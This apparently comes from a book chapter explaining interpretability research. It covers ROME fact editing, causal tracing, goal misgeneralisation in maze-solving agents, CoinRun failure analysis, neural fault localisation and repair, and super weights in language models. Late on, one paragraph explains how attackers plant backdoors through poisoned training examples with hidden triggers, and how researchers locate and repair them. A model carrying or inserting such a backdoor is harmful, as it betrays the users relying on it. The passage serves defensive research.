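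Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Late states on the last token of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from them.

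At the earlier site, the feed-forward blocks had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed its full name, and that attention later moves those facts to the end of the sentence. The method locates facts only roughly, though, because restoring a single block has so little effect that researchers restore the blocks of several neighbouring layers together, often five or ten.

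### Rewriting one fact

A lasting edit has to change the network's weights, whereas tracing changes only its states. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), developed by Meng and colleagues, changes one set of weights, W, in one feed-forward block. W turns the activations of the block's neurons into the vector that the block adds to the running vector. ROME treats W as a linear associator that maps a *key*, k, to a *value*, v = Wk. The key is the pattern of neuron activations on the last token of the subject's name, and the value carries facts about the subject.

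To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the editor needs a key for the tower and a new value. It gets the key, k\*, by averaging the neurons' activations over 50 short random texts that end in the tower's name. It finds the value, v\*, by searching for an output that makes the model predict "Rome", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a". The penalty is there so that the model does not forget what kind of thing the tower is. The new weights are then

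Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The term v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the value the engineer wants and the value the layer now gives. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which keys the layer commonly receives. The change is "rank-one" because it responds to one input direction and changes the output along one direction, like a single piece in parameter decomposition.

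The linear associator with weights of 11 and −2 gives 5 for the key (0.6, 0.8) and 10 for the key (0.8, −0.6). Suppose an engineer wants to raise the first key's output by 2, to 7. If those are the only keys in the sample, C has no effect, and the formula adds 1.2 and 1.6 to the weights, making them 12.2 and −0.4. The first key now gives 7 and the second still gives 10, although both weights have changed. But the key (1, 0), which overlaps with the edited one, now gives 12.2 instead of 11.

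If the sample instead contained (1, 0) nine times and (0, 1) once, the edited key would still give 7. The output for (1, 0) would rise by only about 0.20, but the output for (0, 1) would rise by about 2.35, compared with 1.6 before. The formula changes the outputs for common keys less than those for rare ones, so an edit could mostly damage facts that few people would think to check.

Meng and colleagues tested their editor on false facts, because a model might already give a true one a high probability. They used three main scores. *Success* is how often the edited model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. *Paraphrase* is the same measure for rewordings of the prompt. *Neighbour* is how often the model still gives the correct object the higher probability for similar subjects, such as other sights in Paris. These are the results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each made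 separately.

| Method | Success | Paraphrase | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary training on the new fact, one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Changing selected "knowledge neurons" | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME changed nearly every targeted answer and lowered the score on facts about neighbouring subjects by only 2.7 points. The method that picked out individual neurons for each fact barely worked, which suggests that a fact is easier to change through a pattern across many neurons than through a few selected ones. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before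 the edit.

The edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same statement with Seattle first, so changing both takes two edits. Chalmers cites a similar failure in which a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome does not name it when prompted with "Rome has a tower called". A person who had learned that the tower was in Rome would be expected to recall the fact in both directions.

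### Where tracing points and where edits work

Meng and colleagues took the success of edits in the middle layers as confirmation that the facts were stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already got right, and tried editing each one at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work best where the tracing effect is strongest.

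At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Tracing explained little of the variation in edit success, partly because the edits were so easy. Average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editors and other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. The results were similar for 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers.

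They suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the running vector, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what others contribute. Suppose three layers favour Paris over Rome by 1, 3 and 1, for a total of 5. Tracing would point to the second layer. An engineer could instead change the first layer's contribution from 1 to −7, and the total would become −3, in favour of Rome. The second layer would still favour Paris by 3. (In a real model the later layers also respond to the change, so the sum is not this simple.)

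Tracing can also mislead about storage because a saved running vector includes everything the earlier layers have added. Restoring it at layer 15 restores their contributions too, so a large effect there shows that the information has arrived by layer 15, not that layer 15 supplied it. Meng and colleagues partly dealt with this by blocking the feed-forward contributions during restoration, which showed that the middle blocks matter. Even so, other weights may hold the same fact, or supply it when the input is a different sentence.

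### One fact, three wordings

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, a tool for inspecting edits, traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL under three wordings.

| Prompt to be completed with "Paris" | Layer with the strongest effect |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

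The layer identified for the Space Needle's location likewise moved between 18 and 14. These are a few hand-picked examples, and Benz and colleagues say the results tended to fall in a similar region of the model. Tracing may therefore be good enough to identify a region but not a layer, since the layer found with one prompt can change with the next.

Their tool also shows which words the running vector makes most likely at each layer. When the unedited model completed "Elon Musk was born in", the first sign of South Africa appeared among the ten most likely words at layer 39. After an edit at layer 17 changed his birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24. The edit looks more like a second, stronger signal that arrives before the model would normally have recalled the answer than a replacement of the old fact. If it had replaced the old fact, the new answer should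 have emerged at about the same depth as the old one.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) examines models that start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the words on both sides. Park and Jo traced facts to the same site as in ordinary models, the feed-forward blocks in the early to middle layers on the subject's last token, but the effect was weaker and more diffuse. The best layers for editing overlapped with that site but didn't match it exactly, so they chose the layers by trying out edits.

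Edits to a one-token answer worked in both kinds of model, but edits to longer answers failed much more often in the diffusion models. This happened because the editor chose its new value only for a completely blank answer, whereas the model also passes through stages with some words filled in. Including those stages when choosing the value fixed most of the problem. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a fact is too entangled with others to change.

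Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, are more positive about tracing and conclude that it is a useful guide to where to edit. In a model that answers spoken questions, they found factual information in both the part that processes sound and the part that processes language. Editing one layer in each part gave an average score of 77.6 over the three usual measures, compared with 71.4 for sound alone and 64.1 for language alone. But their layer-by-layer comparison covers only the three layers that tracing ranked highest in each of four cases, and in two of those cases the top-ranked layer gave the worst edit of the three.

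### Implied facts and unrelated facts

A clean edit should also change whatever follows from the new fact. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of changing the US president from Biden to Trump. The first lady has to change too, while the capital, currency and continent must stay the same.

Researchers often test this with RippleEdits, a benchmark from Cohen and colleagues. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates the benchmark's tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince a different sibling. *SUIT* (2025) reports scores over 100 single edits for MEMIT and AlphaEdit, two successors to ROME. MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers, while AlphaEdit allows only changes that leave a set of protected keys unaffected.

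| What the model should do | Example | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the subject by another name | Sibling of Prince, under his full name | 13% | 100% |
| Apply what it knows about the new object | Profession of Prince's sibling | 26% | 48% |
| Recognise the subject from a description | Sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 0% | 0% |
| Keep other facts about the subject | Prince's mother | 22% | 60% |

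The zeros are probably because these editors attach the new fact to the key that the subject's name produces. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't name Prince, so that key may not appear at the edited layers. Edits do sometimes carry over, as when a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome produces advice to fly there to see it.

An edit that leaves a fact's implications unchanged can make the model inconsistent, but it doesn't show that facts lack functional discreteness. Ramsey and colleagues allow that Henry may or may not conclude that his keys aren't in his jacket pocket when he is told they are in the refrigerator. On their account, one belief can change even if the beliefs that logically should change with it do not. If anything, an edit that changes one answer and none of its consequences is too discrete. The 60% result for other facts about the same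 subject is a bigger problem for discreteness, because those facts should have stayed the same.

Edits can also alter facts that have no obvious connection with the target. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) attributes this to the facts' internal representations lying close together, whatever the facts are about. Similarly, the associator's edit disturbed the key (1, 0) only because that key overlapped with the edited one. Testers usually choose in advance which related facts to check, and *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) points out that such tests cannot reveal which other facts an update has unexpectedly corrupted. Much of the damage may therefore go undetected even when the neighbour score is good.

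### Thousands of edits

A single edit can ruin a model. When Benz and colleagues used the editing method ROME to change China's location to Antarctica in GPT-2 XL, the model's perplexity rose fiftyfold. This happens when the subject is a single token at the very start of the prompt, because a far too small denominator in ROME's formula makes the change to the weights enormous. A corrected version of ROME avoids the problem. Because the collapse came from a flaw in ROME, it is weak evidence about how the model stores facts.

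Damage that builds up over many edits is more informative. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) tested five editing methods over 20,877 successive edits. Four of them, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, reduced scores on general language tasks to near zero, typically within 4,000 edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) traces such failures to the directions along which a weight matrix acts most strongly. General abilities depend on these directions, which repeated edits gradually distort. Filtering out the part of each edit that interferes with these directions preserved more of those abilities. So the weights that store facts also support general abilities, as we would expect if storage is shared.

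Newer editors keep working through many more edits. The fifth editor in the comparison kept most of its general scores stable through all 20,877 edits. *HiEdit* (2026), which chooses different layers for different facts, still gave correct answers about both early and recent edits after 20,000 of them. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied editors that rescale each update using running statistics from earlier ones. They proved that, under certain conditions, the updates stay limited in size and get closer to being at right angles to one another. Being at right angles is also what lets the associator's two memories share weights without interfering. Early edits could also make later ones more likely to succeed.

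These results show that much of the earlier damage was avoidable, but not that every other fact survived. For example, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that general abilities remained stable after 10,000 edits, but it measures them with four broad tests, such as judging the sentiment or grammar of a sentence. A model could lose hundreds of obscure facts without scoring noticeably worse on any of these tests.

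### Is the old fact gone?

ROME adds a change to the old weights, so subtracting that change undoes the edit. In the edited associator, subtracting 1.2 and 1.6 restores the weights 11 and −2 and the original answer of 5. In a language model, subtracting the same rank-one change would bring back the Eiffel Tower's old location.

Someone who did not make the edit would first have to find it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports that one can identify the edited layer from a pattern the rank-one change leaves in the weights, and can also identify the changed relation from the edited weights. A model that has stopped giving an answer may still contain what it needs to give it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to remove dangerous or private information.

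### Added facts and learned facts

The success of editing counts against the strongest version of Ramsey and colleagues' conclusion. An engineer can add one fact to a network with heavily shared weights so that it holds under most rewordings and most other answers stay the same. For any key k that the layer receives, the edit adds Λ × (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk to the output, so an investigator can calculate how much the added fact contributed to a given answer, and can remove it to see whether the answer changes. If Clouseau were a language model and an engineer had added his belief about the train, there would be a fact about whether that belief was active when he accused the butler.

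But that calculation requires a record of the edit, and nobody has a comparable record for a fact the model learned in training. An edit shows that the weights can hold a separate item, but does not show that they held the original fact separately. Hase and colleagues' results add to this doubt, since edits succeed in layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact. The side effects also depend on how the model's representations overlap, rather than on how people divide one fact from another. Stored facts therefore seem separable to a useful degree, but less cleanly than sentences in a document.

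A successful edit therefore does not show where a mistake came from, just as in the small network that allowed many repairs. If a model wrongly places a tower in Rome, an engineer may be able to correct the error at a layer that did not contribute to it.

### From single facts to a model's beliefs

Chalmers regards causal tracing as an early form of *propositional interpretability*, which means explaining a system through its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that a bridge is large or wanting to win a game. A list of active concepts, such as dogs and fur, does not show which proposition a model is representing. Investigators would also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition, since representing a war as likely is very different from having war as a goal.

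His long-term aim is a *thought log*, a running record of a system's important attitudes. An entry for a chess program might list its goal of winning, its 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and its resulting goal of making that move. A complete log is probably impossible, because anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of that belief. The log could instead cover the judgements active at a given time, and let people search for lasting beliefs.

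Causal tracing falls well short of this. It tests one fact at a time, and only facts that someone has thought to ask about. Its results can depend on the words in the prompt rather than the concepts behind them. It identifies a representation only by that representation's effect on the output. So far, researchers have applied it to something like belief, not to goals or probabilities.

Chalmers would ideally add a *reason log*, which links each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it, and a *mechanism log*, which records the internal processes responsible. An investigator with both could look up which belief led a model to a wrong conclusion and which part of the network was involved. He expects the work to take decades. He also thinks a system can have beliefs and goals in a broad sense even if nobody designed it to have separate states for them. A useful log might therefore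 identify the belief behind a mistake even if an engineer couldn't delete that belief at any single place in the weights.

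## Can a failure be traced to a state? Small networks and game-playing agents

A network can miss its goal even when every unit works correctly, so investigators have to decide what kind of failure it is before they look for where it happened. Philosophers have discussed this question for ordinary computers under the name *miscomputation*.

### Broken parts and bad designs

Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, classify the ways a computation can go wrong and argue that malfunction is only one of them. They separate errors of functioning, in which a physical part fails, from errors of design. Petricek (2017), in *Miscomputation in software*, explains their finer categories for programs. A slip is something like a typing error, a failure is a good idea the programmer encoded badly, and a mistake is an error in working out what the program should do.

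Petricek's essay, written as a classroom discussion, includes the case of a system that learned from data. In 2016 Google Translate began to translate "Russia" as "Mordor", the land of evil in *The Lord of the Rings*, because some Ukrainians had used the name that way after Russia annexed Crimea. One pupil denies that this was an error, since the program followed its learning procedure. Another thinks the program contained a mistake only if the engineers had to change that procedure, rather than just remove the offending texts from the training data. A third finds it strange that nobody can classify an error until someone has fixed it.

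Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, separates what a system computes from what it should compute. The first depends only on the system's internal structure, while the second depends on something outside it, such as its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history. A system miscomputes when the two differ, so a design error alone can make it miscompute. A computer with a dead battery does not miscompute, because it computes nothing.

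Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, would drop the category of miscomputation. Suppose a logic gate was designed to turn on only when both inputs are on, but damage makes it turn on when either is. The gate still responds to its inputs as its present structure dictates. Dewhurst concludes that there are only hardware problems and errors by designers, programmers or users. He accepts that the kind of mismatch Tucker describes explains what people usually call miscomputation, so the two disagree mainly about the word.

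On both Dewhurst's and Tucker's accounts, a trained network that fails on working hardware has no damaged part for investigators to find. Dewhurst would place the fault in the design or the training. Tucker would say that the whole network miscomputes, because its builders intended it to compute something else. But nobody intended any particular value for a hidden unit, so it doesn't follow that any unit miscomputes. Investigators can still look for a state that misrepresents the world, since, as *The Importance of Miscomputation* points out, a system can compute correctly with false representations. They can also look for a part they can change to repair the failure cleanly.

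Dewhurst also borrows an idea from the philosopher Garson, who argues that some mental disorders are not malfunctions. A child may become aggressive to cope with an abusive home and stay aggressive in a safer one, where the habit causes trouble. The system that produced the habit works as before, but its surroundings have changed. In a very similar way, behavior that a network learned in training can cause trouble when its environment changes.

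### The mouse and the cheese

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which the network tries out actions and training makes the ones that lead to a reward more likely. The reward was for reaching the cheese, which during training was always within a five-by-five area in the top-right corner. When the researchers later put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still navigated the maze well but sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

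In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first studied which destination the mouse chose. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. Using three distances, including the number of steps to the cheese, they predicted the outcome correctly in 82% of mazes. The mouse was more likely to go for nearby cheese.

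They then looked inside the network, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A *convolutional* layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so its activations form grids, called *channels*, that match the layout of the image. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels by eye and found 11 in which high activations marked the position of the cheese.

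To test whether the network uses these channels, they patched in activations from other mazes and checked the mouse's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the activations came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels affect the choice mainly by indicating where the cheese is, but they also carry other information.

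They could also redirect the mouse by hand. Setting a single activation in channel 55 to a high value often sent it to the matching part of the maze, past the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted every square in turn, and averaged the probabilities of the n moves on the direct route:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score per step was 0.647 when Mini and colleagues edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These scores are not success rates. If every move on a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow the whole route without a detour only 1.3% of the time, and 2.6% of the time at 0.695, though it could still arrive after a detour. Real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of these edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese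 that they did not find.

The 11 channels are a good example of readable states because they mark the position of the cheese. But the mouse sometimes ignored an edited position, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, so the failure may lie in how much weight the rest of the network gives to this information rather than in the channels themselves.

Mini and colleagues tried two ways of changing the network's activations. Both could make this failure more common, but neither made it rarer. They first computed the difference between the activations with and without an open path to the extreme top right. Adding this difference made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make that less likely. They then computed the corresponding difference for the cheese. Subtracting it made the mouse ignore the cheese, often as if the cheese were not there, but adding it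 had no effect on how often the mouse went for the cheese.

### A channel for going up

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a post about the same network, examines the failure more directly. It compares the network's activations in two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the mouse had to go up in one and right in the other. In the last convolutional layer, channel 121 was highly active when the way to the cheese led up. When the cheese was in its usual area and the channel's total activation was above 30, the cheese was almost certainly up, and the mouse went up. When the cheese was elsewhere and the activation was above 30, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time, but the cheese usually lay in another direction. A matching channel for "right" behaved in nearly the same way.

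The author then put the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes and ran each maze twice, once normally and once with channel 121 set to zero.

| Result | Share of mazes |
|---|---|
| Mouse found the cheese both times | 36.6% |
| Only with the channel off | 15.7% |
| Only with the channel on | 3.5% |
| Neither time | 42.2% |

Switching off one channel raised the success rate from 40% to 52%, so the channel caused some of the failures. But the mouse also missed the cheese in some mazes where it had found it before, and in 42% of mazes it failed whether the channel was on or off. The mouse seldom needs to go up to reach cheese at the bottom of a maze, but the same change would probably do harm if the cheese were at the top.

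If channel 121 stands for "the cheese is up", it misrepresented the failed mazes. If it stands for "the top-right corner is up", it was correct, and the error came later, when the final layers acted on it. Mazes with the cheese in its usual area help to decide between these readings, because even there the way to the cheese and the way to the corner sometimes differ. When they differed and channel 121 was highly active, the cheese was almost always up. When they differed and the matching channel was highly active, the cheese was to the right in 98% of cases. Both results favour the first reading, and so does the reward, which came from the cheese.

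### Several targets, one set of channels

The grid layout made these channels easy to read. A follow-up, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, suggests that readability depends less on a network's size than on its task. It studies an even smaller network, with five convolutional layers, that plays a maze game called Heist. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order and then a gem.

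No channel was dedicated to any one of these objects. When the author placed different objects at the end of the same corridor, the same channels responded at different levels. Sparse autoencoders did not find a separate feature for each object either. In a maze without locks, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time when its activations were left unchanged. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer sent it to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time.

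The likely reason is that the network marks places the agent still has to visit with strongly negative activations, which rise to nearly zero once the agent collects the object there. Raising every activation therefore makes the layer look as it does later in the game, when the blue key is gone. In a maze with four arms, setting the activations for three arms to zero sent the agent down the fourth every time. The author warns that adding a constant may redirect the agent through a different mechanism from the one the network normally uses.

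If this agent went for the wrong key, an investigator could not trace the error to a unit representing that key, because no such unit exists. The error might be in the overall activation level of a layer, which is a property of the whole state. The investigator could still tell from the grid which place in the maze was involved.

Other recent work looks for the cause of misdirected goals in training rather than in the network. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains maze agents to pursue objects of a particular colour and shape, some in one stage and some in two, and tests how well their training history predicts what they will pursue in unfamiliar mazes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tries to prevent misdirected goals by changing the training method. It also checks that agents with low scores are pursuing the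 wrong goal rather than just playing badly. For example, in a game where a mouse uses keys to open chests and can reach at most three chests, a mouse carrying more than three keys has probably come to value the keys too much. Dewhurst would class both papers as studies of design errors.

### What the platform-game agent saw

In *Understanding RL vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced individual failures step by step. Their agent plays CoinRun, a game in which it runs and jumps past moving enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. At each moment the network receives one image of the game and outputs a probability for each possible action and an estimate of the agent's chance of finishing the level.

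They used a statistical method to find combinations of channels that tend to be active together in the third of the network's five convolutional layers. Many of these combinations responded to one kind of object, such as coins or buzzsaws. They then estimated how much each combination raised or lowered the network's forecast, and displayed these estimates over the image.

The agent failed about one level in 200. In one failure that Hilton and colleagues selected, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. The agent drifted too far to the right and could not avoid the saw when it came back into view. In another, the agent's target platform had moved below the edge of the image. The network has no memory and chooses each action from the current image alone, so its state could not represent an object that had gone out of view. The agent also samples its actions from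 a probability distribution, and bad luck often contributed to its failures.

These explanations show when the failure happened and what information was missing, but they don't identify a state that misrepresented the image. A network with memory might have avoided the saw, so the fault is better described as a limitation of the design.

They also found the reverse, a wrong state without a failure. At one point the forecast jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. In both cases investigators can name a state that misrepresents the world, much as a "dog" unit does when it activates for a cat. But these mistakes were too brief to affect what the agent did, so someone who searched only for misrepresentations could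 find one that didn't contribute to losing any level.

To check their interpretation of the features, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights by hand to make the agent blind to one kind of object. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded the share it lost to each hazard.

| Cause of failure | Original agent | Edited to miss buzzsaws | Edited to miss enemies moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
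| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several causes, or another | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

The first edit affected buzzsaws and almost nothing else. The second also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn round. Both edits were very selective, but they broke an ability instead of repairing one, and they broke it only partly. The original agent lost 32% of levels to buzzsaws when the researchers made them invisible in the game, while the edited agent, playing with visible buzzsaws, lost about 13%. Repeating the edit never produced more than about half of full blindness without harming other abilities, so the network had other ways to detect a buzzsaw.

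The variety of the training levels seems to have mattered as much as the architecture. Hilton and colleagues trained further agents on fewer levels, and two researchers judged whether each agent's features made sense. On average, about 84% did after training on 100,000 levels, but only 20% did after training on 100. The agents trained on 100 levels had partly memorised them and finished fewer than two-thirds of new ones. The judgements were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call their explanation, that varied training leads to interpretable features, highly unproven. If it is right, failures are hardest to trace in the networks that fail most on new levels.

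### Suspicious neurons

Software engineers have approached the same problem with methods for finding bugs in programs. These methods run many tests and rank a line of code as more suspicious if more failing tests and fewer passing tests execute it. Every unit in a network computes its sum on every input, so *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) counts a unit as "executed" only when its activation exceeds a threshold.

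Suppose there are F failing and P passing tests, and a unit is active in f of the failing and p of the passing ones. Eniser and colleagues take three formulas from software testing:

Tarantula = (f/F) / (f/F + p/P)

Ochiai = f / √(F × (f + p))

D* = f³ / (p + F − f)

Here are three invented units in a network that fails 10 tests and passes 90.

| Unit | Active in failing tests | Active in passing tests | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
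|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 18 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 25.6 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| C | 10 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 11.1 |

Tarantula ranks unit B first, although B was inactive in eight of the ten failures. The other two formulas rank A first, and D* ranks C second, although C is always active and so cannot help distinguish failures from successes. In real networks, too, the neurons identified depend partly on the formula. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that Ochiai and another formula, Barinel, often pick out the same neurons, while Tarantula picks out different ones, particularly in convolutional networks.

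Suspicion is also only a correlation. A neuron that responds to blurred photographs will be active in many failures even if it does nothing to cause them. Eniser and colleagues also altered correctly classified images very slightly to excite the suspicious neurons, and the network then misclassified the altered images. This links the neurons to errors, though the alterations would have changed many other activations as well. Eniser and colleagues pick out a set of neurons because the output depends on the combined effects of many, and they write that identifying a single defective neuron "has limited value".

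### Repair by search

In *Arachne*, Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) also try to repair a network. They give each weight two scores, both based on the inputs the network gets wrong. One is the slope of the error for that weight, as in backpropagation. The other is the weight times the activation it carries, which measures how much the weight contributes to the output. They keep every weight that no other weight beats on both scores. To keep the search manageable, they consider only weights that feed the output layer, so they would miss any fault in an earlier layer.

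The next step is a *particle swarm* search. The program tries out many sets of new values for the chosen weights at once, and moves each set towards the best values that it and the others have found so far. It rates each set by

fitness = (repaired + 1) / (error on failed inputs + 1) + (intact + 1) / (error on correct inputs + 1)

where "repaired" is the number of failed inputs that are now right and "intact" is the number of correct inputs that are still right. On a standard set of small photographs, this reduced a network's most frequent type of mistake by 27.5%. It also disturbed other answers less than retraining did.

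Narrowing the search can rule out the best repair. In the small network with two hidden units and one wrong answer, the two weights contribute equally to the wrong output, but w₁ has the steeper slope, so this method would select w₁ alone. Changing only w₁ makes a correct answer wrong, and the only clean repair changes both weights and the bias.

A repair's side effects matter because a working network gets far more inputs right than wrong. If a network gets 9,500 of 10,000 images right, a repair that fixes 1% of the errors and breaks 1% of the correct answers fixes 5 images and breaks 95. *NeuRecover* (2022) therefore reports a break rate, the share of correct answers that a repair spoils, as well as a repair rate. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) describes a simplified version of NeuRecover's method, which looks for weights that affected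 the outputs for failed inputs but not for the inputs the network got right. Changing such weights should do little damage, but there may be few of them when knowledge is widely spread.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, repair networks that treat some groups unfairly, are sensitive to tiny changes in the input, or contain *backdoors*. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding training examples that teach the network to give a chosen answer whenever a hidden trigger appears. To locate a backdoor, Sun and colleagues run the same triggered input through the faulty network and a clean one. They estimate how much each layer contributes to the output in both networks, pick the layers that differ most, and then do the same for the neurons inside them. A search then adjusts the selected neurons together, because the right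 change to one may depend on the others.

The repaired networks typically lost less than 2% of their accuracy. On a score that combines successful repair with accuracy, the method beat earlier ones by up to 10.56% for backdoors and 11.82% for unfairness. Repairing a backdoor comes close to finding a damaged part, because the clean network is a healthy version to compare with, but nobody has one for an ordinary mistake that a network has made ever since it was trained. A small loss of accuracy can also outweigh a repair, since losing two percentage points on 10,000 inputs means 200 more wrong answers overall.

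Sohn and colleagues question whether a misbehaving network contains a fault at all, and use the word "fault" only for convenience. Programmers introduce faults into code, whereas a network's errors emerge from training and its builders expect some of them. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) avoids much of this difficulty by testing tools on choices that people made when they built or trained a network, such as the wrong activation function in certain layers. Because people introduced these faults, there is a record of where they are. Even so, the paper identifies other repairs and accepts them as correct for the real faults in its collection, so a tool that recommends a different change from the one on record may still be right.

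## Can a failure be traced to a state? Language models

Language models have far more parts to search than the maze and platform-game agents, and many of their mistakes occur in the middle of a long text. Researchers have still traced some failures to a single weight, a few neurons or one direction. In other cases, the failure remained whichever small part they removed.

### Single weights that ruin a model

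Apple's *The Super Weight*, a summary of work by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), reports that the language model Llama-7B cannot produce meaningful text once a single weight, out of about seven billion, is set to zero. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues call such a weight a *super weight*. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some larger than the super weight, does little harm.

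The super weight lies in an early layer, at the same compression step of the feed-forward block as most of the critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found. It connects neuron 7003 of the block to entry 3968 of the running vector. The activations entering and leaving it are both extremely large, so researchers can find it by running the model once and looking for the two spikes. The second spike stays in the running vector through the later layers, with the same size and position for every prompt. It lowers the probability of very common words such as "the", and removing the weight makes that probability much higher. Apple lists one to six super weights for each of several other models.

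*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the effect in five models. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a set of four-option questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The model could still often rank the right option first, even though it could hardly predict text. Removing the largest weights instead, in five other models, had no measurable effect, so size alone doesn't identify a super weight.

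Damaging a super weight has drastic effects, but super weights are unlikely to explain ordinary mistakes. The spike they produce is the same for every prompt, so it cannot be why a model gets one question right and the next one wrong. Removing the super weight after a wrong answer would probably eliminate that answer, but it would also eliminate most right answers.

Subramanian and colleagues also tried to improve models by training only their largest weights. Accuracy on the four-option questions fell to about 25%, the level of guessing, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights from the same matrices in OLMo-1B raised accuracy from 61% to 64%. Apple lists only two super weights for that model, so nearly all the weights in the failed experiment were large but not super weights. Even so, the result suggests that the weights whose removal does the most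 harm may not be the best ones to adjust.

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar concentration in mixture-of-experts models. Removing a very small number of their feed-forward blocks sharply lowers output quality, particularly in mathematical reasoning.

### Is 9.11 greater than 9.8?

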